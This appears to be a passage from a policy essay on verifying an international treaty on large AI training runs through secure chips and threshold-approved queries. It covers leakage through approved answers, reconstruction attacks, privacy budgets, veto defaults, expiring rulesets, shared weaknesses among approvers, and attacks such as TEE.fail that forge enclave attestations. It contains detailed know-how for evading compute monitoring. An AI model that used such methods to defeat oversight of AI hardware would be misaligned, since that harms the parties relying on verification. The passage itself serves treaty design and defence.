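The gaps are more serious together. The setup was meant to hide the prompts from Google, but Google owned the uninspected code, supplied the operating system, ran the cloud and vouched for the attestation. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude against them, but here the cloud provider was also one of the two parties. AVERI had good reason to accept this, since Google would have gained little from cheating in its own demonstration and the worst likely outcome was a spoiled set of questions, but state A could not accept the same arrangement from state B.

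Both pilots also used the simplest possible approval rule, in which two parties had to agree. They were not threshold schemes, and the parties were not rivals. If AVERI had refused, it would only have lost a chance to test the model, and no third party could have approved the test over its objection. The pilots show that two organizations can review and jointly run a program on each other's secrets, which is a real advance over using five rows of public data. They provide almost no evidence about whether five approvers could do the same if some were trying to deceive the others.

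### Secrets inside a permitted answer

An allow-list blocks hidden output channels, but a query can still leak information through its approved answer. Suppose A supplies a query with a hidden part, and the approvers agree that it may report B's total computation. The query returns 9.12640317 × 10^26. A's hidden code could have replaced the last four digits with the date of B's largest run, 17 March. This would take only basic arithmetic, which the allow-list permits, and B would see only a very precise number.

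A simple defence is for the visible part of the program to round every total to two digits after the hidden part has finished, which leaves much less room for a message. Timing can also carry a message. The program could deliberately take a second longer when the run was military, for example, so the device should release answers on a fixed schedule. The safest rule is that no party may hide code in a query whose answer it will receive. B could still hide code that protects its own secrets, but then A would worry that the hidden code was changing the answer.

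### Harmless questions that add up

Approvers who understand a query perfectly may still misjudge it if they consider it alone. Repeated yes-or-no questions about the size of a run are the simplest example. Suppose the approvers know that B's largest run was between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. If its true size were 4.2 × 10^25 and A halved the range each time on a logarithmic scale, the search would begin like this:

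| Question | Cut-off (operations) | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 × 10^25 | Yes | 3.2 × 10^25 to 10^27 |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10^26 | No | 3.2 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 7.5 × 10^25 | No | 3.2 × 10^25 to 7.5 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 4.9 × 10^25 | No | 3.2 × 10^25 to 4.9 × 10^25 |

After ten questions, A would know that the run used between 4.20 × 10^25 and 4.23 × 10^25 operations, a range of less than 1%. Each question resembles the one the approvers accepted at the start, so an approver who objected to the seventh would have trouble explaining what was wrong with it. A cap of two new cut-offs a year would stretch the search to about five years, by which time the size of the run would hardly matter.

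Totals can leak information in a similar way. If B's twelve data centres used 9.1 × 10^26 operations last year, and all of them except one in the north used 8.3 × 10^26, then the northern one used 8 × 10^25. Neither total reveals this alone. A, B and C might approve the first query and C, D and E the second. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any two approving groups share at least one member, here C, but to notice the leak C would have to remember the first query and do the subtraction.

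Repeated answers to a single approved query can reveal information that no one answer contains. Suppose the approvers allow a monthly count of all the AI chips in B's data centres. If B opens one new data centre in June and changes nothing else, the difference between the May and June counts is the number of chips in the new building. Each approver therefore needs a complete record of past queries and answers, and should consider what the next answer would add.

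### Why adding errors is not enough

B might ask the machine to make every answer slightly wrong. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003 that small errors give much less protection than one would expect against reconstruction attacks, in which someone works out most of a secret dataset from many inexact answers about it.

Suppose B has made forty training runs, and A wants to know which served a military purpose. A may ask how many runs in any group were military, and the machine returns a number that may be off by up to 1. After asking about every possible group, A looks for any list that labels each run as military or civilian and is consistent with all the answers.

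A's list mislabels at most four of the forty runs. A has asked about the exact group of runs that the list labels military but that were civilian. The true count of military runs in that group was zero, so the machine's answer was at most 1. The list's count is within 1 of that answer, so the group contains at most two runs. By the same argument, the list labels at most two military runs as civilian. In general, if the machine's answers are never off by more than E, A mislabels at most 4E runs.

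Forty runs form more than a trillion possible groups, so this version of the attack is impractical. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that for large datasets, an attacker can ask about random groups and needs only moderately more questions than there are records. This works as long as the errors are much smaller than the square root of the number of records. With 10,000 records, for example, errors of a few units would not protect them. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* cites what Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth called the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery, that overly accurate answers to too many questions inevitably destroy privacy.

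### Budgets for disclosure

The discovery of these attacks led to differential privacy, a way to measure how much a series of answers reveals. A method of answering has a privacy loss of ε if changing any one record in the data multiplies the probability of each possible answer by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, an answer that had a 50% chance could have at most about a 55% chance after one record changed. The losses from separate queries add up, so the approvers could set a total budget of ε = 1 and allow ten queries at 0.1 each before the machine stops answering.

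This works well for large populations. For a simple count, the usual method adds random noise with a typical size of 1/ε, so each of the ten answers would be off by about 10. That error makes no difference in a log with millions of users, but it makes a count of forty training runs almost useless. A more basic problem is that differential privacy conceals whether any single record is in the data, while the purpose of a treaty on large training runs is to detect even a single very large one.

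For questions about individual runs, the approvers could count bits instead. An answer of m bits can distinguish at most 2^m possibilities. Suppose each of B's data centres has a budget of 15 bits a year. The present yes-or-no query, run every month with the same cut-off, would use 12 of them. A could use the remaining three for new questions, such as narrowing the possible size of the largest run from a range spanning a factor of 1,000 to one spanning a factor of about 2.4. The device would not list all forty runs unless the approvers first raised the budget.

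The device would need to keep the running total in its secure memory, next to the version number that prevents rollback, or B's rivals could reset the total by reinstalling the firmware. All recipients should share one budget, because A and C could secretly combine their answers. Raising the budget should require the strictest threshold, just as changing the list of signers does.

Budgets create a new way to obstruct inspections. Parties friendly to B could use up the budget on trivial queries early in the year, before B started anything suspicious. The rules could prevent this by reserving a few bits for urgent questions. The number of bits also does not measure harm, since one bit could tell A that B has a secret military programme, while a hundred bits about the colour of B's server racks would tell it nothing useful. The approvers would still have to judge each question, but the budget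 would limit the damage from their mistakes.

### Refusals that reveal the answer

A machine could check each true answer and refuse to release it if, combined with the earlier answers, it would reveal something forbidden. Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2005 that such refusals can reveal the fact they are meant to protect, even though this method seems safer than a fixed budget and seems to allow more answers. Shmatikov uses their paper to teach the problem in *Query Auditing*.

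Suppose B has three data centres, no two of its runs are the same size, and the machine must never reveal the exact size of the largest run at any particular site. A asks for the size of the largest run across all three sites and learns that it was 6 × 10^25 operations. This is allowed, because the run could have taken place at any of them. A then asks for the largest run across the first two sites. If the answer were smaller than 6 × 10^25, A would know that the largest run took place at the third site, so the machine would refuse. It would have no such reason to refuse if the answer were 6 × 10^25, since A wouldn't know which of the two sites ran it. A can therefore infer from a refusal that the third site's largest run was 6 × 10^25 operations.

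Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim's solution was simulatable auditing, in which the machine decides whether to refuse using only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, not the true answer to the new question. Anyone with that record could predict the decision, so they learn nothing new from a refusal. In the example, the machine would always refuse A's second question, because one of the possible answers would reveal too much. The drawback is that it would refuse even when the true answer was harmless. Refusals under the bit budget also reveal nothing new, because the decision depends only on how many bits the machine has already released.

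Votes can leak information too. A, C, D and E normally don't know what is in B's log, so their refusals reveal nothing about it, but B's refusals can, because B knows what the log contains. If B had accepted cut-offs of 10^26 and 8 × 10^25 but opposed one of 6 × 10^25, the others would suspect that it had a run between 6 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 operations. B could avoid this by opposing every new cut-off, whether or not it had anything to hide, but that would also block questions it could safely have answered.

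A better solution is to vote before the data exist. In January, the approvers could settle every question about runs that will start after July, including follow-ups and the conditions for asking them. B would know its own plans but not yet every result, and its vote would reveal less than a refusal mid-investigation. The Estonian researchers' study plan did something similar by fixing the permitted questions in advance. Under a treaty, however, the approvers would have to foresee most of what they might need to ask, and B would have six months to arrange its training runs around the questions.

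## Veto and deadlock: what happens when the parties disagree

Suppose A, C and E sign the query for listing every training run, but B does not. Under the both-rivals rule, the query cannot run. B may object to the query, or its signing office may have lost its key. B may also accept the query but refuse to sign until A lifts a ban on chip exports. Each case calls for a different remedy, but the devices respond to all three in the same way because a missing signature doesn't show why B didn't sign.

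### Refusal, absence and holding out

A veto is meant to let a party refuse a query it thinks is bad. The others can then narrow the query, perhaps to runs above 5 × 10^25 operations with dates rounded to the quarter, and ask again. If an approver is absent, the parties need a backup key or a deputy. Neither a narrower query nor a substitute approver helps when an approver is holding out for a concession that has nothing to do with the query. The others can only grant the concession, wait, or arrange things beforehand so that a delay does them little harm.

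B may well disguise what it is doing. It could report a broken signing machine while it finishes a secret training run, or complain about privacy while it bargains over chips. A treaty could require every approver to publish a signed yes or no within, say, fourteen days. That would distinguish silence from refusal, but not an honest refusal from a hold-out. Dropping silent approvers from the count would let anyone who could cut E's internet connection reduce the number of signatures a query needs. Counting silence as a yes would be even worse, because the same attack would produce E's consent.

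Simple absence is the easiest of the three to estimate. If each approver is independently unavailable 5% of the time, all five are available 77.4% of the time (0.95^5), so a 5-of-5 rule fails 22.6% of the time. A 3-of-5 rule fails only when at least three are missing, about 0.1% of the time. Most absences end after a few days and only delay a decision, but losing a key is permanent. The last column of this table assumes that each approver has a 1% chance per year of losing its key and that nobody replaces lost keys.

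| Rule | Approval impossible at a given moment | Approval permanently impossible within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 22.6% | 39.5% |
| Both rivals plus one | 9.8% | 18.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| Weighted, six of nine votes | 1.6% | 5.4% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Under 4 of 5 or 3 of 5, the remaining approvers can do much better than the last column suggests by replacing each lost key before the next one disappears. Under 5 of 5 they can't, because replacing a key is itself a change that needs the missing signature. The both-rivals rule has the same problem if A or B loses its key. The first column is probably too optimistic for every rule, because a war or a shared software fault could make several approvers unavailable at once.

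### A lost key at the cryptographers' election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not decrypt the result of its 2025 election. Its members had voted online for a month to fill seven posts, Heise's *WTF* reported. The voting system, Helios, required all three trustees to decrypt the result together. Two uploaded their parts, but the third had irretrievably lost a private key, in what IACR (2025) called an honest mistake.

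The association voided the election and scheduled a new one for 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates. The trustee resigned and a successor took over. The association also promised written instructions for trustees and a new threshold of 2 of 3.

The old 3 of 3 rule prevented any two trustees from reading individual votes by themselves, which the 2 of 3 rule allows. If each trustee were unavailable 5% of the time, the new threshold would reduce the chance of failure from 14.3% to 0.7%. For a scholarly society, that seems well worth a somewhat greater risk of collusion, but rival states may disagree.

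IACR could also recover easily, because its members only had to vote again. If the approvers lost the key to B's encrypted logs, nobody could repeat a year of training runs to recreate them, so the approvers would depend on whatever copy B had kept. A would also be less willing than a society like IACR to believe that a key was lost by accident if B reported the loss the week before a query B might not want answered.

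### The default determines who gains

When the approvers can't agree, something still has to happen in the data centres. The party that minds this default least can hold out longest. In the running example, there are four obvious defaults:

| Default | Effect in the data centres | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| The old query stays | Devices keep asking only about runs above 10^26 operations | B, and developers who train just below the limit |
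| Verification stops | Training continues, but no answers leave | States with something to hide, or with good spies |
| The hardware stops | Every covered chip locks | Parties with few AI chips, or with a way around the lock |
| A baseline ruleset applies | Small jobs and existing models run, but large training runs don't | Users of existing models, and whichever developer is ahead |

Keeping the old query when the parties disagree avoids a crisis, which is its main attraction. But it also lets B refuse every improvement for years without losing anything, while B's developers stay just below the limit.

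Stopping verification is more dangerous. Aarne and Petrie point out that states under a verification-only agreement still own large amounts of unrestricted computing power (*International Security Applications*, 2025, Part III of their series on hardware guarantees). If the agreement collapsed, these states could immediately redirect that power to forbidden work, and a very fast race might follow.

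B could therefore threaten to let verification lapse, but the others should ask whether it would really prefer a race. Aarne and Petrie give a simple model of when a state gains by breaking an agreement. Continued cooperation is worth 1, winning a race is worth 1.5, and both losing and a catastrophe that harms everyone are worth 0. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a state that wins any race it survives with probability p expects

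1.5 × 0.9 × p

from racing. This is more than 1 only if p is above 74%. When an agreement lapses openly, neither side gets a head start, so two equal rivals would each have a p of about 50% and expect only 0.675. B's threat would be a bluff unless it valued winning at more than about 2.2 or was already far ahead. However, the model treats defeat by a rival as no better than a global catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is unrealistic and that racing may be more tempting than the model implies.

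A hardware stop gives a holdout the most leverage. Suppose a stop costs A $100 million a day and C $5 million. After thirty days A would have lost $3 billion and C $150 million, so C could demand a large concession and A would have good reason to grant it early. Aarne and Petrie worry especially about an approver that has secretly learned to bypass the lock on its own chips. That approver could disable its rivals' chips by refusing to sign, while its own kept running.

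A baseline ruleset makes a lapse much less harmful, but "restrictive" can mean two things. A restrictive baseline forbids large training runs if the device controls how people use the chips, whereas it releases very little information if the device only answers queries. B would dislike the first and might well prefer the second to any ruleset the others would propose, so the treaty has to specify which meaning applies.

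### Why vetoes entrench the existing rule

Political scientists have studied the same problem in legislatures. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as a person or group who must agree before the status quo can change. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move apart, and as the views within each group become more alike.

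Suppose the approvers disagree only about how many bits each data centre should disclose per year. B's ideal figure is 5, D's is 20, A's is 60, C's is 80 and E's is 100, and each prefers figures closer to its own ideal. The current ruleset allows 12 bits, one for each monthly answer. If A and B both have vetoes, the figure stays at 12, because any increase would make B worse off and any decrease would make A worse off.

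The same reasoning shows how many possible rules each voting system would lock in place:

| Rule | Figures that nobody could change |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Only 60 |
| Both rivals plus one | 5 to 60 |
| 4 of 5 | 20 to 80 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 to 100 |

With a 4-of-5 threshold, parties A, C, D and E could raise the present 12 bits to any figure below 28, the point at which D would prefer the old rule. With a 3-of-5 threshold, A, C and E could raise it to any figure below 108.

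An additional veto doesn't always make change harder. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) describes a veto player as "absorbed" when its position lies between those of the others, because any change they accept will also suit it. If the ruleset allowed 70 bits, for example, A and B would both accept a cut to any figure between 50 and 70. D would accept all of those too, so giving D a veto would make no difference. E wants more disclosure than either rival, so a veto for E would block every cut.

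The European Union made the opposite change. Its governments normally decided by unanimity in the Council of Ministers until the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting. Hundreds of new laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. Tsebelis attributes this to the loss of national vetoes. That is probably part of the reason, but governments presumably gave up their vetoes because most of them already wanted the market.

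People who like an existing rule want it to last, so Tsebelis does not claim that change is better than stability. E should want more vetoes if it thinks the present query protects privacy well, and fewer if it thinks dangerous training is escaping notice. But a political system that can't change its policies may still be unstable in other ways. Judges or officials may start making policy themselves, or the regime may collapse. Similarly, a treaty secretariat might quietly redefine "training run", or A might leave the treaty.

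A veto protects the existing rule only if that rule stays in force when the parties disagree. If the rule expires, the veto protects the default that replaces it. Suppose the 12-bit ruleset lapses on 31 March and no disclosure follows. B would rather let it lapse than renew it, because 0 bits is closer than 12 to its ideal of 5. The others could get B's signature only by reducing disclosure to less than 10 bits. Now suppose instead that the chips will stop on 31 March if the parties don't agree, and that B considers this as bad as disclosing 100 bits. B would then accept any figure below 100, so the change of default alone raises its limit tenfold.

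### Rulesets that expire

Aarne and Petrie's basic design makes new rules difficult to pass but old ones easy to renew. Every approver must sign a new ruleset, which includes an expiry date, perhaps three months away. Each device uses an internal clock to check the date and locks if its owner hasn't installed a newer ruleset by then. The first versions might last only a month so that approvers could correct mistakes quickly. Later versions could last longer, unless AI changed so fast that the rules needed constant revision.

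Expiry forces owners to keep their devices up to date, but it could also cause a shutdown every time negotiations fail. The design therefore lets a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the current ruleset. B could still veto the list of runs, but if it also refused to renew the yes-or-no query, A, C and D could extend that query for another three months without B.

It is harder to decide how many signatures an extension should need. If one is enough, any approver can cheat. Suppose all five agree in June to a stricter ruleset that limits training runs to 5 × 10^25 operations. B signs it in public, then secretly signs an extension of the old ruleset and uses it in a few of its own data centres. The devices there have no way of knowing that a newer ruleset exists. Requiring more signatures makes this trick harder but makes it easier to block an extension:

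| Signatures needed to extend | Smallest group that can secretly keep the old rules | Smallest group that can force a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |

With only three approvers, even a bare-majority rule lets two of them coerce the third, as Aarne and Petrie point out. Approvers A and B could refuse to sign an extension unless C accepted their terms. Without an extension, all three parties' chips would stop, but A and B could sign one together, install it on their own devices and never give C the file, so that only C's chips stopped. Making devices check the public ledger for extensions as well as updates would prevent this, because C could find the file there and use it too.

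Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that some people might welcome this kind of leverage, because approvers could use it to demand safer AI or a fairer share of the benefits. But approvers could use it just as effectively to make worse demands.

Aarne and Petrie suggest two other remedies for secret extensions. One is attestation with rollback protection, which would catch most cheating in known data centres, but a state could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit and install them somewhere secret. The other is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and refuse to sign two conflicting rulesets. This would work only if no copy of the key existed elsewhere, and they leave the details to future research.

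Secret extensions are less of a threat to a system that only answers queries. Once the approvers had agreed on a new query, A would expect every registered data centre to answer it, and B could not do so using the old software.

### A floor that no vote can remove

A device with a baseline ruleset doesn't have to lock when its current ruleset expires. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the baseline could allow any computation on a small cluster, perhaps about as large as criminals could build from consumer chips anyway. The baseline could also permanently allow certain workloads, such as running models that particular authorities have confirmed are safe. They compare this to a bill of rights, because no group of approvers could take these uses away. A hospital in B could keep using an approved diagnostic model however long the deadlock lasted.

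With such a baseline, refusing to renew a ruleset would be a much weaker threat. If the baseline covered most uses other than research, the approvers might not need a separate way to extend rulesets. States without a veto might also be more willing to accept majority rule, since they could revert to the baseline whenever they disliked a new ruleset. Major states would probably still refuse to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely. Aarne and Petrie also expect that a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware.

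A system that only answers queries could have a simpler baseline. All five approvers have already accepted the yes-or-no query, so it could run indefinitely, while more detailed queries would expire unless the approvers renewed them. B could then end an intrusive query by withholding its signature, but it could not stop verification completely. The permanent query would still become outdated as smaller training runs became more dangerous, and B would have little reason to help update it.

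Aarne and Petrie also consider the more radical view that a veto over the whole industry is good. Advanced AI could have consequences for everyone, possibly including human extinction, so perhaps its development should continue only while all the major stakeholders consent. This would be most practical if research and deployment used separate chips, because a veto would then stop research while chips in hospitals and banks kept running under the baseline.

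The argument depends on who counts as a major stakeholder. Under the both-rivals rule, the consent of "all the major stakeholders" would mean that of two governments and any one of the other three approvers. A party could also use its veto for reasons other than safety. A state that had fallen behind could claim to be acting out of caution while blocking everyone's research until the leader shared its technology.

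### Consent to keep going

In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes fitting industrial AI hardware with a trusted chip that would let it keep running only with new signatures each week from all three of a set of major international bodies. At least one of the bodies would have to be independent of any military. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Buterin would use this system only if legal liability for harm seemed too weak a safeguard.

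If approvers ignore a proposal for a new query, the old one stays in place, but if one of Buterin's three bodies ignores its weekly task, the machines stop. Any one of these bodies can therefore impose a pause that nobody can vote to override.

This makes reliability much more important. If each body had a 1% chance of missing any given week, there would be a 79% chance of at least one accidental stoppage each year. To reduce that to 5%, each body could miss only about one week in 58 years. The bodies could sign four weeks in advance to prevent accidental stoppages, but then a deliberate pause would take up to four weeks longer to begin.

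The signatures would not name particular devices, and the chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, so nobody could keep one state's chips running without keeping everyone's running. A and B therefore could not deny C an extension while using it themselves. Exemptions for armed forces would also be difficult, and Buterin considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. But a body that owned no chips would lose little in a stoppage, so it could still withhold its signature to win a concession.

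A manufacturer or regulator could issue the operating licences that Petrie and Aarne propose only after auditors had seen evidence of compliance. If B refused to answer an approved query, the regulator could withhold a licence from B alone. But it could also do this over an unrelated trade dispute, which Buterin's scheme would not allow.

Buterin would leave consumer hardware out and expects the nuisance of weekly signatures to discourage anyone from including it later. He sees the scheme as temporary, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

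A thief who stole all three keys could keep the chips running but would not learn any secrets. Stolen approval keys for a verification system are more dangerous because they could authorize a query that exposes B's training runs. Regular renewal would still suit intrusive queries. If the approvers had to sign the list-of-runs query again every quarter, it would lapse when they lost interest or stopped trusting each other, instead of continuing for years because nobody could get enough votes to repeal it.

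### Urgent repairs

A flaw in a query may need correcting faster than five approvers can review a new program. If the flaw leaks B's secrets, the best immediate response is to stop the query. Any one approver could be allowed to suspend it for 72 hours, and continuing the suspension would require three signatures. An ally of B might abuse this power to hide a training run, but the device could keep recording and run the query on the missing days afterwards. If each approver could use the power only once a quarter, all five acting in succession could delay an answer by only 15 days.

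Other flaws make a query miss activity it should detect. Suppose the device counts a training run that pauses for an hour as two separate runs, so that a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations looks like two of 8 × 10^25. Suspending the query would make matters worse. A would want new code immediately, but B might have a reason to delay it.

Majority extensions don't solve this problem, because renewing an old ruleset also renews its flaws. Even after everyone has signed a correction, an owner who benefits from the flaw can keep using the old version until it expires. If rulesets are valid for three months and the approvers finish the correction at a random point in that period, the old version has about six and a half weeks left on average. With a one-month period, it has about two weeks.

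Petrie and Aarne's design allows different thresholds for different kinds of update, so the approvers could create an emergency route that needs only two signatures. But a device can't determine whether a new program is a repair, so two approvers could call the query that lists B's runs a repair and install it, even if the normal route requires B's consent.

Tsebelis gives an example of politicians using a second route. When President François Mitterrand's opponents controlled the French parliament, he refused to sign government ordinances that they wanted. They passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. Approvers who lost a vote on a new query would have a similar incentive to report an urgent flaw in the old one.

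An emergency route therefore needs limits that the device can enforce regardless of what the repair does. A separate layer of firmware that emergency updates could not alter could limit output to one bit per data centre each month, released at a fixed time. A malicious repair could then change what that bit meant, which might be serious, but it could not export the list of runs. The repair should expire after perhaps fourteen days, and renewing it should require the normal threshold. Otherwise, two approvers could keep a temporary rule in force all year with 26 consecutive repairs. Even in an emergency, changes to the list of approvers, the thresholds or the disclosure budget should require the strictest threshold.

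Reviewing a repair creates a risk, because anyone who reads the correction can work out the flaw. If A's engineers learn on Monday that pausing a run hides it, and A's devices don't receive the correction until Friday, A has four days to start a hidden run. The corrected query should therefore also check stored records from before the repair. A could still exploit the flaw during those four days, but it would have to expect the other parties to find out on Friday.

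## Independence: when several approvers are really one

A two-signature emergency route is safe only if two approvers rarely fall under the same control, and the same is true of three approvers under a 3-of-5 rule. The proofs that a threshold scheme prevents forged approvals and keeps encrypted data secret assume that the attacker controls fewer than the k approvers required. Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, present the usual definition of security as a game. The attacker takes over any parties it chooses, receives their keys, and tries to tell which of two messages was encrypted. If it takes over k or more parties, the game counts as a loss for the attacker even if it read the message. A 3-of-5 scheme with a correct proof can therefore still fail completely if three approvers work for the same person.

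Cryptography can't check whether approvers are independent. An approver can prove that it knows its private key, but not that nobody else knows it. One official with five laptops could create five keys, give five such proofs and pass every test in the protocol. To find out whether five approvers are separate decision-makers, someone has to investigate who owns, pays and commands them, and what equipment they use.

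### What one shared weakness costs

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each of five approvers, by theft, bribery or threats, and that success against one doesn't help against another. The chance of compromising exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², and adding the chances of four and five gives about 0.12%. If there is also a 1% chance that a single flaw exposes all five keys, the total becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 1.1%, which is almost ten times as high.

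| Rule | Attacker can approve, no shared flaw | With a 1% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.11% |
| Both rivals plus one | 0.04% | 1.04% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 1.00% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 1.00% |

Moving from 3 of 5 to 4 of 5 would cut the risk almost fortyfold if there were no shared flaw, but with the flaw it cuts the risk by only a tenth. Halving the chance of the shared flaw would bring the risk for 3 of 5 down to about 0.6%, which is lower than requiring all five to approve, and would not give any single approver a veto.

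Weaker links between approvers also raise the risk. If the five are independent except that whoever compromises A also gets D's key, the chance of a false approval under 3 of 5 rises from 0.12% to 0.76%. All these inputs are guesses, since nobody has a record of treaty approvers to estimate them from. The chance of a shared flaw is the hardest to guess because the flaw may come from a link nobody has noticed.

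### Ronin and Multichain

Ronin is a blockchain that Sky Mavis created for its game Axie Infinity. In 2022, a withdrawal across its bridge to other blockchains needed signatures from five of nine validators, according to Ronin's *Community Alert*. On 23 March, hackers forged two withdrawals and took 173,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 25.5 million USDC (a token worth a dollar).

Ronin's *Back to Building* explains how the hackers got five keys. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, and the hackers reached all four after compromising one employee. The fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, an organization associated with the game. In November 2021, the DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf because of a surge in users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so whoever controlled Sky Mavis's systems could still get the DAO's signature. The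 company noticed the theft six days later, after a user couldn't make a withdrawal. The FBI attributed it to North Korea's Lazarus Group.

The hackers needed to compromise five validators. They could do that by breaching only two organizations, Sky Mavis and one other, and the forgotten permission meant that breaching Sky Mavis was enough. The company then announced that withdrawals would need eight of nine signatures, as Fortune (2022) reported, and planned to have 21 validators within three months. That threshold would have stopped thieves who held five keys, but it also lets any two validators block every withdrawal. Extra validators help only if other organizations run them. The forgotten permission is perhaps the more useful warning for a treaty. If E ever lets D's engineers sign for it during a staff shortage, that permission should expire automatically.

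Multichain, another bridge, used secure multiparty computation to divide control of its keys among several servers. Its user agreement promised that no one person could control the keys, according to Fantom Foundation, a customer that later sued. Chinese police detained Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun, on 21 May 2023. The team then learned that all the servers ran under his personal cloud account, which nobody else could open, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023). The police also had his computers, phones and hardware wallets.

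In early July, about $130 million left the bridge. Blockworks' *Multichain* reported that the team held Zhaojun and his sister responsible. But Web3 Is Going Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* reported that the team blamed an unknown party, and that the sister moved about $107 million more a few days later to try to protect it. Fantom won its case by default because Multichain did not appear. In *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), the Singapore High Court judge relied mainly on Fantom's account and made no finding on whether Multichain had misled its customers.

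The cryptography may have worked as designed. Dividing a key among servers in one account protects it if a server fails, but not from the account's owner or from anyone who detains the owner. A single arrest meant that the team could no longer use the keys and somebody else could, which are the two failures that thresholds should prevent. Treaty inspectors would therefore need to ask practical questions about each approver, such as who pays for its servers and who can reset the password.

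### Mapping the links

The parties could look for such links before they agree on a rule. For the five approvers, an inspection might find the following:

| Approver | Courts that can compel it | Main source of money | Signing software | Maker of the chip that holds its key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | Library 1 | Company in A |
| B | B | B | Library 2 | Company in B |
| C | C | C | Library 1 | Company in A |
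| D | A | Member firms | Library 1 | Company in A |
| E | C | Foundation in A | Library 3 | Company in A |

Under a 3-of-5 rule, this group has at least three single points of failure. A flaw in library 1 could expose the keys of A, C and D. The chip company in A could build a weakness into the hardware of everyone except B. State A could also put legal pressure on D and financial pressure on E, which would give it the three approvals it needs. None of these would be enough under the both-rivals rule, because B shares nothing with the others, and this gives B, at least, a strong reason to favor that rule.

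Legal compulsion is hard to detect because the state can also order silence. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an author whose company uses enclaves, gives national security letters as an example. The US government uses these letters to demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer, and it issued over 11,000 of them in 2023. The author argues that a state with legal power over both the cloud provider and the chip maker could defeat an enclave completely. This is partly speculation, since it assumes that chip makers keep the secret keys they put in their chips. Still, the guarantee that Trask and colleagues describe for enclaves depends on the provider and the chip maker not colluding, and one government could force both to cooperate.

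E could protect itself by dividing its key among offices in A, B and C and requiring two of them to sign. No single government could then compel E's signature, although two could, and E would take longer to approve anything. Dividing the key would protect D less if nearly all the large AI firms are in A, because A could threaten the firms instead of the key holders.

Funding creates dependence more slowly. If a foundation in A pays most of E's budget, nobody has to tell E how to vote, because E's directors can guess which votes would endanger next year's grant. An audit of E's keys would not reveal this influence. A treaty could have all the states fund E by a fixed formula, several years in advance, so that none could cut its budget in response to one vote, although E would still have to think about the next renewal.

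Shared software is easier to fix. At Bybit, three signers approved the same theft because they all relied on one website. Suppose each signing library has a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes its users' keys, and each approver still has its own 5% risk. If all five use one library, the chance of a false approval is the same 1.1% as before. With two libraries it rises to about 1.3%, because one of them must still serve at least three approvers, enough for a false approval, and a flaw in the other can give the attacker two of the three keys needed. With three libraries and no more than two approvers on any of them, the chance falls to 0.4%, and with five libraries it is 0.2%. The parties would have to make sure that the libraries were really different, since programmers copy code and can misread the same specification in the same way.

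### Enclaves with the same weakness

Hardware offers fewer choices, since most server enclaves in use come from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. In September and October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment could extract the secret keys behind Intel's attestations and use them to forge attestations that passed the standard check. One forgery described nonsensical software and still received Intel's highest trust rating.

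The earlier attacks affected older servers, but the last one, TEE.fail, worked on the latest Intel and AMD enclaves and also broke the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on those enclaves, according to SecurityWeek. The targets included dstack, the system that releases keys only to programs on an approved list. In a related test, researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of the Secret Network blockchain, where a single fake machine was enough to obtain the secret that every machine held.

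The makers replied that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restated that these physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for a fix. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reported that Nvidia also excludes physical attacks. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objected that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to guard against. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence at the time that criminals had used TEE.fail.

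The makers exclude attacks by the owner of the building. That is reasonable for ordinary cloud customers, because armed guards and biometric locks keep strangers away from the servers in a large data centre, and a cloud company would ruin its business by stealing from its customers. But a treaty needs protection from the owner, and the guards in B's data centre work for B.

The approvers' own keys are less exposed to physical attacks, since a thief would have to get into three guarded buildings in different countries. But A, B and C could each work on their own machines for months without anyone seeing.

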